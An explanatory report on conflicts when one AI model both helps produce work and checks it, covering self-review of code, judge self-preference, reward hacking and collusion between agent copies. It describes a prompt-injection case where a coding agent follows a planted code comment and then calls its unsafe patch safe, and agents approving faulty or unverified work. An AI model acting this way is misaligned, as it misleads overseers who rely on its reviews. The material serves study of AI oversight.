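# Conflicts when one AI system both assists a model and polices it

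## What does it mean for one AI system to help and to check?

Developers often have one AI model help make a piece of work and then monitor, grade or approve it. This is common in software, where coding assistants review code they wrote. It also happens in training, where a model grades the answers that it or its successors will learn from. Whether the two jobs interfere with each other matters because people act on the model's judgment when they merge the code, run the command or train on the score.

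Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug in a shared software project. A comment in one of the project's files, made to look like a note from the maintainers, recommends an unsafe way of building a database query. The agent follows the comment, and its fix opens a security hole. When the user asks in the same conversation whether the change is safe to merge, the agent says yes. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) built tests of this kind in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They planted such comments in code, kept the cases where a model had followed them, and asked the model to rate the risk of its own patch or decide whether to approve it.

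An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It reads files, runs commands, takes in the results and continues until the task is done. GitHub, a widely used host for shared code, describes a user who assigns a task to its Copilot agent before lunch and comes back to a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before it joins the project's main code. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The text it receives for a given answer is its context. A session is one continuous conversation, and its history stays in the context, so when the agent answers the question about merging, its context includes its own earlier work. A new session uses the same weights but starts without that history.

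The writer is the model, or the single call to a model, that produces the work or takes the action. The checker is the model or call that monitors, criticises, grades or approves that work or action. A model has a double role when it both helps the writer and acts as its checker.

### The forms it takes

In the simplest case, a model reviews its own work. Copilot's coding agent runs Copilot's code review on its changes and revises them before it opens a pull request. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which 47% of engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations rely on agents for this kind of self-review. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), research agents score their own idea, then their own experiment, then their own paper, and revise for up to three rounds if a score falls below a threshold. GitHub lets users choose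 the model behind its coding agent, so when Copilot reviews its own code, the product has both roles but a single model may not. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) states that OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks.

A model may also advise on someone else's work, or repair it, and then approve the result. GitHub's documentation describes how Copilot can do each of these. Copilot comments on a person's pull request and suggests edits. The user can click "Fix with Copilot" to pass a comment to the coding agent, which can commit the repair to the same pull request. The user can then ask Copilot for another review, which covers Copilot's own repair as well as the person's work and can end in an approval if an administrator has allowed it.

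One copy of a model can also do the work while another copy checks it. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a system in which one Claude agent builds an application and a second tests it. The second agent clicks through the running program as a user would, grades it and reports faults to the first. The two agree beforehand on what counts as finished. In early runs, the second agent found real faults, reasoned that they were not serious, and approved the work.

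The last form occurs in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A fixed rule or a test can score a sum or a program, but developers often use a model to judge essays. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a simple version of this as a baseline, in which a frozen copy of the starting model judges each answer. A verdict of "Yes" scores 1 and anything else scores 0. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the model being trained is itself the judge on tasks that are hard to verify, and training improves both its answers and its judging. Anthropic has Claude rank possible responses, and those rankings can be used to train later Claude models.

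### What writer and checker can share

These forms differ in how much the writer and checker share. They may share a conversation, weights, training data, a reward and the authority to approve, and a developer can separate any one of these and leave the rest shared.

The conversation is the easiest part to separate. A same-session review happens inside the conversation that produced the work, with the instructions, intermediate reasoning and abandoned options still in the context. For a fresh-session review, the developer opens a new conversation and gives the same model only the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compares this to code review by a colleague who did not write the code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) includes an intermediate condition, in which the new session also receives the original request, and others that bring in different models.

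Cross-model review uses a reviewer with different weights, usually a model from another developer. The choice of weights is separate from the choice of session. Anthropic reviews the code of its Claude Code product in fresh contexts, but every AI reviewer is Claude, as paddo (2026) pointed out in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. Khullar and colleagues did the reverse. They put one model's patch into another model's conversation as though the second model had written it, so the conversation still looked like a shared session even though the weights had changed.

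Models with different weights can still be trained on much the same text, and they can fail in the same places for other reasons too. In *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026), eleven models from seven families were asked to convert old Python code to the current version of the language, and they tended to fail on the same snippets. The paper attributes this to the task itself, so shared training data is only one possible explanation. A developer can also give the checker extra training or information that the writer lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge has a reference passage that is hidden from the model that answers.

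The same underlying model can be rewarded for different things. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a grader used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises some false alarms, whereas a reviewer in daily use must avoid false alarms or people will turn it off. They expect a single checker built for both purposes to risk failing at both.

An AI reviewer's authority can depend on its settings. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval toward the number a project requires. Administrators can restrict it to certain files. When the setting is off, Copilot's review still includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, but a person decides. GitHub also bars the person who asked Copilot for a change from supplying the required approval for it, but this rule does not restrict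 the model.

### How to measure a checker

In a made-up example, a checker must block or approve each of 100 proposed changes, 20 of which are bad.

| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Good changes | 10 | 70 | 80 |

Recall is the share of bad changes that the checker blocks, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of blocked changes that are bad, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The false approval rate is the share of bad changes that the checker approves, here 5 of 20, or 25%. If the checker either blocks or approves every change, the false approval rate is one minus recall.

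Precision and recall can move in opposite directions. A more permissive checker that blocked 9 of the bad changes and 3 of the good ones would have a precision of 75%, better than before, and a false approval rate of 55%. Developers sometimes want a move in this direction. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for precision on purpose, on the reasoning that a comment is worth making only if it does more good than harm on average:

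P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A quiet reviewer may therefore be doing what its developers intended.

Reddy and colleagues measured how often models wrongly approved code converted from Python 2 to Python 3. Much of the trouble came from division, because dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. On the snippets that contained traps of this kind, 262 conversions silently changed what the code did. The researchers asked each model, in a separate call and without telling it whose work it was, whether the conversion preserved the original behaviour. The models approved 83 of the 262, or 31.7%. The rate ranged from zero for several models to 100% for one. In one case, that model correctly explained that the two versions of Python divide differently, but concluded that nothing had changed because the operator was the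 same.

Those figures do not yet show leniency, which means approving bad work more often than an equally skilled, unconnected checker would. The study had no such checker for comparison, and some of the models may have been poor at spotting the fault in anyone's code. A checker that is generous to everyone can also look biased toward its own work until someone checks how it treats the work of others. When three research agents scored 117 papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, the strictest and the most generous differed by 2.8 points on average, and most of that gap applied to every author alike.

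The source of the test items also matters. An on-policy test uses work the checker has just produced, and an off-policy test uses fixed work from elsewhere. Off-policy tests are easier to run and repeat, but they can't detect a weakness that appears only when a model judges its own fresh work.

### Four routes to leniency

If a checker approves too much of its own model's bad work, the problem could have any of four causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

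One problem is that a checker may favour itself. It may show self-preference, rating its own output above other output of equal quality, or self-attribution bias, rating the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the checker's own.

A model can make an error when helping and miss it when checking, even if it doesn't favour its own work. A model that is wrong about how Python 3 divides whole numbers will write a faulty conversion and then approve it, and it would approve the same fault in someone else's code. Starting a fresh session removes the history of the work but doesn't correct the mistake about division.

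Adaptation to feedback changes the writer. If training rewards whatever gets past the checker, the writer gets better at passing, whether or not its work improves. In the training runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score from the checker used in training was at or near its highest at the end of every run, and with weak checkers it kept rising after the score from an independent panel had peaked. This can happen even when the checker's only connection to the writer is its feedback.

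Collusion is leniency that serves an aim or an exchange shared by the checker and the writer. *PROVE* (2026) describes two agents that each do tasks and check the other's. The rule is to accept a partner's work only after reading its full log, but the log is too long for the channel between them, so an agent that follows the rule must reject. One agent keeps rejecting work and being told that it was correct, and by the fourth episode it accepts. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tests whether such habits last once the rewards stop or a new partner arrives. The *PROVE* example is close to adaptation, because the agent learned to break the rule from the feedback itself. Approval rates alone cannot distinguish collusion from adaptation, since Khullar and colleagues warn that failures resembling collusion can arise in models that are very unlikely to be scheming.

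### The case for one model in both jobs

Developers have reasons beyond convenience to give one system both roles. The system that wrote the work has the request, the constraints and the rejected alternatives in its context, and a checker without them may flag a deliberate choice as a mistake. *Cross-Context Review* treats this history as a burden because it anchors the model's judgment. Still, information helps a checker. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer with access to the whole project and the ability to run code caught more critical faults, and raised fewer false alarms, than one that saw only the changed lines. A fresh session can also use that kind of knowledge if someone provides it.

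Using one system for both jobs is also cheaper. A model that has already read a long conversation can reuse its stored computations for a follow-up question, while a new session has to read the material again. Separate agents also add delay and need to be coordinated. Given the same one-sentence request for a game maker, Anthropic's system of planner, builder and critic cost more than twenty times as much as a single agent, although the price covered a far more ambitious build as well as the checking. The single agent's game did not respond to the player's input, while the three-agent system's game did. Rajasekaran later found that, with a stronger model, the critic was unnecessary overhead on tasks the builder could already do reliably alone but still helped on harder ones.

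Another argument for using one system for both roles in training is that judging draws on the same reasoning as answering. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that combining the two gave robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations.

Finally, checking code may be easier than writing it, because a single failing case can show that a change is wrong, while writing a correct one can require a broad search through possible solutions. Trębacz and colleagues tested this by giving OpenAI's reviewer different amounts of computation on bugs that people had already confirmed. With a small fraction of the computation the writer had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. The test could not count bugs that nobody had noticed, including any that both writer and checker miss. As computation was reduced, the reviewer's performance also fell faster on code written by a model than on code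 written by people, so the advantage is least secure on the code that a model in the double role has to check.

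## Why do human institutions keep helping and checking apart?

Accountants had rules against one person both helping and checking long before software had AI reviewers, and economists have explained why a person who helps may check badly. Their explanations depend on people having salaries, reputations and limited energy, so only some of them apply to copies of a model.

### Separation of duties and self-review

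Suppose one clerk at a company can add a supplier to the books, enter the supplier's invoice and release the payment. The clerk could invent a supplier and keep the money. The clerk could also type an extra zero by mistake, and the payment would go out before anyone else saw it. If a colleague has to release the payment, the clerk would need that colleague's help to commit the fraud, and a mistake would go through only if both of them missed it.

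Accountants call this separation, or segregation, of duties. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, includes it in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), its framework for federal managers. Managers divide the authorising, recording and reviewing of a transaction among different people so that no one person controls all of it. An office too small to do this has to find another control. The 2025 edition stresses controls that prevent bad payments over those that find them later.

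Auditors face a related problem, because they give investors an opinion on whether a company's accounts are reliable, but their own firm may have helped produce those accounts. In its code of ethics, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) calls this a self-review threat, meaning that an accountant may not properly evaluate an earlier judgment or piece of work on which the current job relies. The threat covers work by anyone in the accountant's firm, so giving the audit to a colleague does not remove it. A typical case is a firm that installs a client's financial systems and then reports on how well they work.

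The code treats having something to lose as a separate problem. One example of a self-interest threat in IESBA's pronouncement *Objectivity of Engagement Quality Reviewer and Other Appropriate Reviewers* is an accountant discovering a significant error in the firm's own earlier work. The accountant has seen the error but may not want to report it.

For listed companies, banks and other clients of wide public interest, the code forbids the audit firm from providing any service that might create a self-review threat to the audit. For smaller clients, the firm can sometimes use safeguards instead, such as giving the advisory work to staff outside the audit team. International standards also require the partner who led an audit to wait two years before reviewing the quality of that client's audits.

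The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for other services than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, the United States passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Section 201 bars a firm from providing certain services to a listed company it audits, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing and management functions. Many of these produce figures or systems that the auditor would then have to examine. Other services, including tax advice, are legal if the client's audit committee, a group of its directors, approves them in advance. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the rule on tax advice left some tax practitioners unsure what they were allowed to do.

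### Does advisory work make audits worse?

The evidence for a general harm is weaker than these strict rules might suggest. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used fee figures that US companies had only just begun to disclose. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditor were more likely to report profits that just met or beat forecasts. They also made larger discretionary accruals, accounting adjustments that managers can use to move profit between years. Both are signs that an auditor may have let managers make the accounts look better than they should.

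Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) re-examined this result in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* Companies that are doing unusually well or badly tend to have unusual accruals anyway, so the researchers adjusted for performance. They then found no systematic evidence that auditors had compromised their independence.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) used a more direct measure in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They checked whether auditors of companies in financial distress had warned that the company might not survive, a warning that clients dislike. Auditors who earned larger non-audit fees were no less likely to give it. The researchers attributed this to auditors fearing lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they valued the fees.

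Another argument is that advising a client helps the audit, because the firm learns things about the client that its auditors can use. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that later had to correct their published accounts with companies that did not. Higher fees for tax services were associated with fewer corrections, as the argument predicts. Fees for financial systems design and internal auditing, two services that Congress had banned, had no significant link to corrections. Higher fees for a miscellaneous group of other services were associated with more corrections.

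None of these studies assigned services to companies at random, and a well-run company may both buy more tax advice and make fewer mistakes. The studies also measured fees, so they mostly tested whether money makes auditors more lenient. They provide less evidence on whether people are bad at judging their own earlier work, the problem closest to an AI model reviewing its own code.

### Paying a supervisor to report

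Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models an owner who can't observe a worker and hires a supervisor to do so. The worker knows whether the job is easy or hard, and gains by pretending that an easy job is hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, and can hide that proof but not forge it. Before the supervisor reports, the worker may offer a secret payment for silence.

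Say that hiding the proof is worth 10 to the agent, at the owner's expense, and that 60% of any secret payment reaches the supervisor. The rest disappears in the trouble of arranging and concealing it. The agent will offer at most 10, so silence is worth at most 6 to the supervisor. The owner must therefore pay at least 6 for a report:

reward for reporting ≥ share that arrives × value of hiding = 0.6 × 10 = 6

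The owner pays 6 to save 10 and is better off by 4. The 1986 paper doesn't include the loss in transit, which Tirole added in later work. Without that loss, the owner would have to pay 10 to save 10, and the supervisor's information would seem to be worth nothing.

Whether it is worth anything then depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk. If proof turns up in a quarter of cases, a reward of 10 is worth 2.5 on average. A supervisor who doesn't mind risk will accept a basic salary 2.5 lower, so preventing collusion costs the owner nothing overall, but one who can't tolerate a year without the reward will refuse the cut.

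Heavier punishment alone does not prevent collusion. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, point out that a manager who faces a larger penalty will also offer a larger bribe. If the penalty rises from 10 to 20, the owner's minimum reward in the example rises from 6 to 12. Their model also distinguishes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but do not collude.

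The owner can instead make less depend on the report. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) uses this to explain why bureaucracies follow rigid rules even when their officials know a better course. An official with little discretion has few favours to trade, but the organisation also makes less use of what the official knows.

### Paying one party to look on both sides

The other model, in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), does not depend on a bribe. Tirole presented an early version in a 1992 lecture, published in 1993. A decision-maker needs evidence for and against a policy and has to pay someone to look for it. The decision-maker chooses between two opposing causes, A and B, and the status quo. Searching for evidence on one side takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. If evidence turns up for only one side, that side wins. If it turns up for both or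 for neither, the status quo stays.

The important assumption is that pay can depend only on the decision. A contract can tie pay to which policy won, but good evidence is hard to describe in advance. The searcher therefore earns the same for finding strong evidence on both sides as for doing nothing.

Take x = 0.6 and a searcher who earns a bonus whenever either side wins. Searching only for A brings the bonus 60% of the time. Searching for both brings it only when exactly one search succeeds:

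2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

The second search lowers the chance of a bonus from 60% to 48%, and it takes effort. Raising the bonus only increases the loss. Tirole shows that if x is above one half, no set of payments based on the decision will make one person search both sides.

When x is below one half, getting one searcher to do both searches is possible but expensive. With x = 0.4, the second search raises the chance of a bonus from 40% to 48%, so the bonus must be at least 12.5K to make that search worthwhile. At that minimum, the searcher earns 6K on average for work that costs 2K. Two advocates, each of whom earns a bonus only when their own side wins, will do the same searching for an average of K each.

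The searcher may also be able to hide evidence. With x = 0.6, a searcher who finds evidence on both sides can hide one side's evidence and still collect the bonus. The second search now raises the chance of a bonus to 84%, so the searcher has a reason to carry it out. But in 36% of cases, the decision-maker sees evidence for only one side when the searcher found evidence for both. An advocate for A who comes across evidence for B also has no reason to mention it, and the status quo may survive only because one side kept quiet.

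Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, studied what happens when advocates take turns, as when a spending ministry proposes a budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. If both search at once over a long period, an early success by one can discourage the other, who can no longer win outright. To keep both working, the decision-maker must then pay them more than enough to compensate for their effort. If they take turns, the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. If the first makes a successful case for the proposal, the second earns a bonus for returning the decision to the status quo. This is close to code review, where the reviewer starts from a finished proposal and tries to stop it. Taking turns saves money, but it makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

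### Which reasons apply to copies of a model?

The bribery model requires only that the checker gain something from silence. A copy of an AI model could meet that condition even though it earns no fees, has no career and receives no money from the writer. If money were the only possible gain, silence would be worth nothing to the checker, and the owner would not have to pay for a report. But if training rewarded the AI model whenever its work was accepted, it may have learned to favour acceptance in either role. If both copies want the same outcome, the checker gains from silence without a bribe, so no value is lost in making the payment. In the example, silence would then be worth the full 10 to the checker instead of 6. The economic argument can't establish whether current models act on shared aims, which is a question for the experiments on collusion.

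A copy also lacks what may keep human auditors honest. If DeFond and colleagues are right, auditors resist the pull of fees because they have more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation. The company that sells the model has a reputation to protect, but it can pass that concern on to a copy only through training and the controls it builds. The fact that a copy earns no fees is therefore not enough to show that it will check more strictly than a person would.

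Copies of a model compare least well with separate people in what they know. Tirole's supervisor has already found the proof and needs the reward only as a reason to hand it over. A model that doesn't recognise a fault has nothing to hand over, so changing its rewards at that point won't help. A second clerk catches honest mistakes largely because the two clerks have different training and different gaps in their knowledge. Two copies have the same weights and so the same gaps, even in a fresh session. IESBA's standard treats even a colleague in the same firm as too close to be an independent check.

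The case for combining the roles is also weaker for models than for audit firms. An audit firm learns about a client by working there, and much of that knowledge stays in its employees' heads. With models, the developer can give a separate checker most of the information the helper had.

The cancelling problem from *Advocates* would arise even without salaries or tiredness. With x = 0.6, the second search lowers the chance of reward from 60% to 48% even if searching takes no effort. A model trained on the final verdict alone could therefore learn to stop after making one side of the case. But a developer can often reward the evidence itself, which Dewatripont and Tirole assume an employer can't do. In software, for example, a program can confirm that a test fails on the new code. Tirole notes that with such rewards one searcher does as well as two. The argument for opposed rewards, which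 debate between copies tries to put into practice, is therefore strongest for essays, research plans and other work where individual faults are hard to confirm.

Separation of duties needs the fewest assumptions, because it limits what any one party can do regardless of its motives. A coding agent that follows a planted comment can't merge the unsafe patch if someone else must approve it. This protection is weaker if the approver is a copy of the agent that reads the same comment and is also misled by it. The payment office would have the same problem if the second clerk confirmed an invoice by calling the phone number printed on it.

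## Do models favour their own work when they judge it?

Models often pick their own answers when they act as judges, but much of this is because strong models often have the better answer and weak judges often can't tell which answer is better. Once researchers account for both, the remaining favouritism ranges from none in some models to a great deal in a few.

The usual test of self-preference gives a judge model a request and two unlabelled answers, one of which it wrote, and has it pick the better one. Many judge models favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time.

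### Bias or a better answer?

In a made-up example, a judge model and a rival model answer the same 100 maths problems, and exactly one of them is right on each problem. The judge is right on 60. When it compares the unlabelled answers, it picks its own 70 times.

| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's answer is right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Rival's answer is right | 16 | 24 | 40 |

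Picking itself 70 times looks like bias, but 54 of those choices were correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, call this legitimate self-preference. Their measure of harmful self-preference is how often the judge picks its own answer when it is wrong and the other is right, here 16 of 40, or 40%. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the gap between how often a judge picks itself and how often it deserves to win:

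70% − 60% = (40% × 40%) − (60% × 10%)

The judge gave itself 16 points of credit that it had not earned (the first product) and withheld 6 points that it had earned (the second).

Even the 16 undeserved wins may have nothing to do with who wrote the answers. The judge couldn't solve those 40 problems, so it may also be unable to recognise a correct solution. To check, a researcher can replace the judge's wrong answers with a third model's wrong answers to the same problems. If the judge picks those 14 times out of 40, or 35%, only 5 points are left for self-preference:

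P(picks its own wrong answer) − P(picks another model's wrong answer) = 40% − 35%

Essays and advice have no answer key, so researchers compare a model's judgments with people's preferences or a vote among other models. Comparing only with people can overstate self-preference, because AI judges may share tastes that people lack. Suppose people prefer a model's essays in 50% of comparisons, the model itself prefers them in 62%, and unrelated models prefer them in 58%. Then 8 of the 12 extra points come from a taste common to AI judges, perhaps for longer answers, and only 4 are specific to the model that wrote the essays.

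### Two early explanations

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether a model prefers a text because the model wrote it. They further trained models to recognise their own text, and found that self-preference rose in line with this ability. They also trained models on other properties of text, to check that training alone did not cause the increase.

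Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a different cause in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). They suggest that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge that favours familiar text would appear to favour its own work.

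### How much bias is left?

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested eleven judges on maths, general knowledge and programming, and compared each judge's answers with those of the same seven models. Models that solved more problems also judged better. Two of the largest judges were right more than 95% of the time when they picked their own maths answer and only one answer was correct. On problems they had got wrong, though, strong models were more likely than weak ones to pick their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, picked its own answer on 86% of the maths problems it had got wrong and 73% of the general-knowledge ones.

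Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments, including that one, and added the swap of wrong answers. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own work. In the introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to poor judging. In the abstract, they use the same figure for something else, but the results for individual models fit the introduction.

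That average hides a pattern. These are the results for Qwen2.5 models of increasing size on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to a chat assistant:

| Weights | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over picking another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
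| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model picks its own worse answer over a better one about half the time, which is no better than chance, and does the same with another model's worse answer. The largest model makes far fewer mistakes, but in more than half of the cases where it wrongly picks its own answer, it doesn't make the same mistake when another model wrote the worse answer.

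The answers in this comparison came from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reached the opposite conclusion about size. It measured bias as the share of wins a judge gives itself minus the share that a panel of three other models gives it. By that measure, the half-billion-weight model had a bias of 41.7 points and the 14-billion one only 2.1. But a judge that picks at random gives itself about half the wins even if it deserves almost none, so it will look very biased. The swap shows that small models are mainly poor judges, while the larger ones have a modest but real bias towards their own answers.

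The panel did correct another kind of mistake. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against a Llama model from Meta, while the Llama model gave Qwen only 50.0%. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, more than Qwen gave itself, so Qwen's higher figure does not show self-preference. The panel is a rough standard, though, since it agreed with people on only 74 of 100 comparisons in a separate check.

### Grading against a checklist

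Comparing two answers is less like approving code than grading one piece of work against a list of requirements, or rubric. Narrow yes-or-no questions might also seem to leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models both write and grade. For the programming tasks, a judge had to say whether a program would pass each test, and the researchers knew the true result. They compared each judge's false approval rate on its own failures with its average rate on failures by unrelated models. These are five of the twelve:

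| Judge | Own failures approved | Unrelated models' failures approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

The ratio exaggerates the difference between strict and generous judges. Llama 4 Maverick has a larger gap in percentage points than Claude, but a smaller ratio because it approves so much of every model's work. GPT-5 stands out on both measures.

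GPT-5 was also the best of the twelve at programming, so its few mistakes may be unusually hard to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that GPT-5 and one other strong model had both failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to approve its own program as the other model's, depending on the model.

The effect was much weaker elsewhere. On simple instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but only two results were statistically significant. On medical advice, GPT-5 gave itself over 4 points more out of 100 than its usual strictness would predict, while two Llama judges were harder on their own work than on others' work. The medical figures probably understate the bias, because the reference verdict came from a vote that included a model from each judge's own family. When the researchers excluded that family from the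 vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

Judges can also favour work by related models. GPT-5 approved failed programs by GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, about 12 times as often as those by unrelated models. A developer who replaces a checker with a related model may therefore keep much of the bias.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, looked for the same tendency in seven languages. People compared 2,205 pairs of answers, and twelve models judged the same pairs. The researchers calculated how much more each judge favoured itself or a related model than people did, then subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges. For nine of the twelve pairings, the result was between 5.2 and 11.0 points above zero. The bias was largest on overall quality and naturalness, and smallest on safety.

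Judges did not reliably favour models from their own family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of GPT-4, an older model in the same family, by 7.0. It judged GPT-4 only in English and itself only in the other six languages, so language may explain part of the difference. Llama 3.3 marked down its own answers by 3.2 points. If every judge rates the same pairs, the human preferences cancel out when the scores are subtracted, so a positive score shows that a judge disagrees with unrelated models but not which of them is right.

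Most of the judges in these experiments are much less capable than current models, so the figures may not hold for newer ones. But greater ability does not reliably remove the bias. Of the twelve models that Pombal and colleagues tested on programming, GPT-5 wrote the best programs and judged programs most accurately, yet it had the highest ratio.

### What causes it?

Some evidence supports the idea that models favour their own work because they recognise it. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges with publicly available weights whether they had written each piece of work. Judges approved their own failed programs 1.88 times as often as those of unrelated models when they recognised the program as their own, and 0.72 times as often when they didn't. This does not prove that recognition causes the approval, because a program that a judge recognises is probably typical of that judge and may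 contain its typical mistakes.

Familiarity explains less of the bias than Wataoka and colleagues suggested. If it were the only cause, the bias would disappear among texts that were equally predictable to a judge. But among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, the nine judges still had a combined ratio of 1.48. The ratio was close to 1 for medical advice and simple instructions, but those tasks showed little bias in the first place.

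Length and style matter too. Across all twelve judges, the ratio for programs rose from 0.9 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs to 5.3 for the longest quarter, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, and the bias of one small Llama model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

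Rewriting an answer makes it harder to recognise, but also removes a style the judge may like. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, compare such a judge to a writer who imitates an admired author. The writer would like the result for its style, and would like the same style in someone else's work.

A judge may also miss its own mistakes for the same reason it made them, as in the earlier example of a model that is wrong about division in Python 3. Another model's program can fail the same test because of a different mistake, which the judge catches. The swap of wrong answers doesn't rule this out either, because the replacement may contain a different error. A better control would show the judge someone else's work with the same mistake. Without that control, GPT-5's results show that it is a poor check on its own code, but not that it favours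 that code.

The same distinction helps explain why researchers disagree about whether more reasoning helps. A judge that reasons more can catch more faults in everyone's work without becoming more even-handed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found little sign of improvement after the swap. In the checklist study, reasoning raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy on simple instructions from 84% to 92%, but its ratio, if anything, rose from about 1.0 to 1.6.

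### Attachment to a name

Lehr and colleagues studied a different kind of self-preference, in which a model favours its own name and its maker. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each. On its public website, GPT-4o paired names and words in its own favour 98% of the time when the other name was Gemini. Through the interface that programmers use, it did so 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

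The website gives the model a hidden instruction that begins by telling it that it is ChatGPT. When the researchers added a similar line to the programmers' version, the preference for GPT returned. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time. Models even favoured a made-up system called Kingo when told they were Kingo. The preference therefore followed the identity in the instructions, whichever model was running.

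A model's assigned identity also affected its advice, though by less. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate a security product on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave the GPT-powered product 5.74 and the Gemini-powered one 5.62. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.60 and 5.88. Across the tests on job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the models' answers favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time. Telling models to be neutral and unbiased lowered this only to 64.9%.

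This bias probably explains little of the judging results, because the answers in those experiments were anonymous. It could matter when a checker can see who made the work, as when a pull request names the agent that wrote it. When a model reviews its own work in the same session, the conversation shows that the work is its own.

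## Do models go easier on actions they have just taken?

Models often go easier on an action they have just taken when asked, in the same conversation, how safe or correct it was. But when someone proposes a correction to their work, they seem about as willing to accept it as outsiders are.

The tests of self-preference mostly compared different pieces of work, so differences in quality could explain part of the result. Researchers who study self-attribution bias keep the action the same and change only where it appears in the conversation.

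### One action in three places

Khullar and colleagues presented actions in three ways. In the same-turn version, the model writes a patch and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn version, the patch is in the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the fresh-context version, the user starts a new conversation with a message that contains the patch and asks for a rating. The first two versions present the patch as the model's own.

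The researchers separately varied who had produced the action. In on-policy tests it was the model doing the rating, and in off-policy tests it was another model or a person, even where the conversation presented the action as the rater's own.

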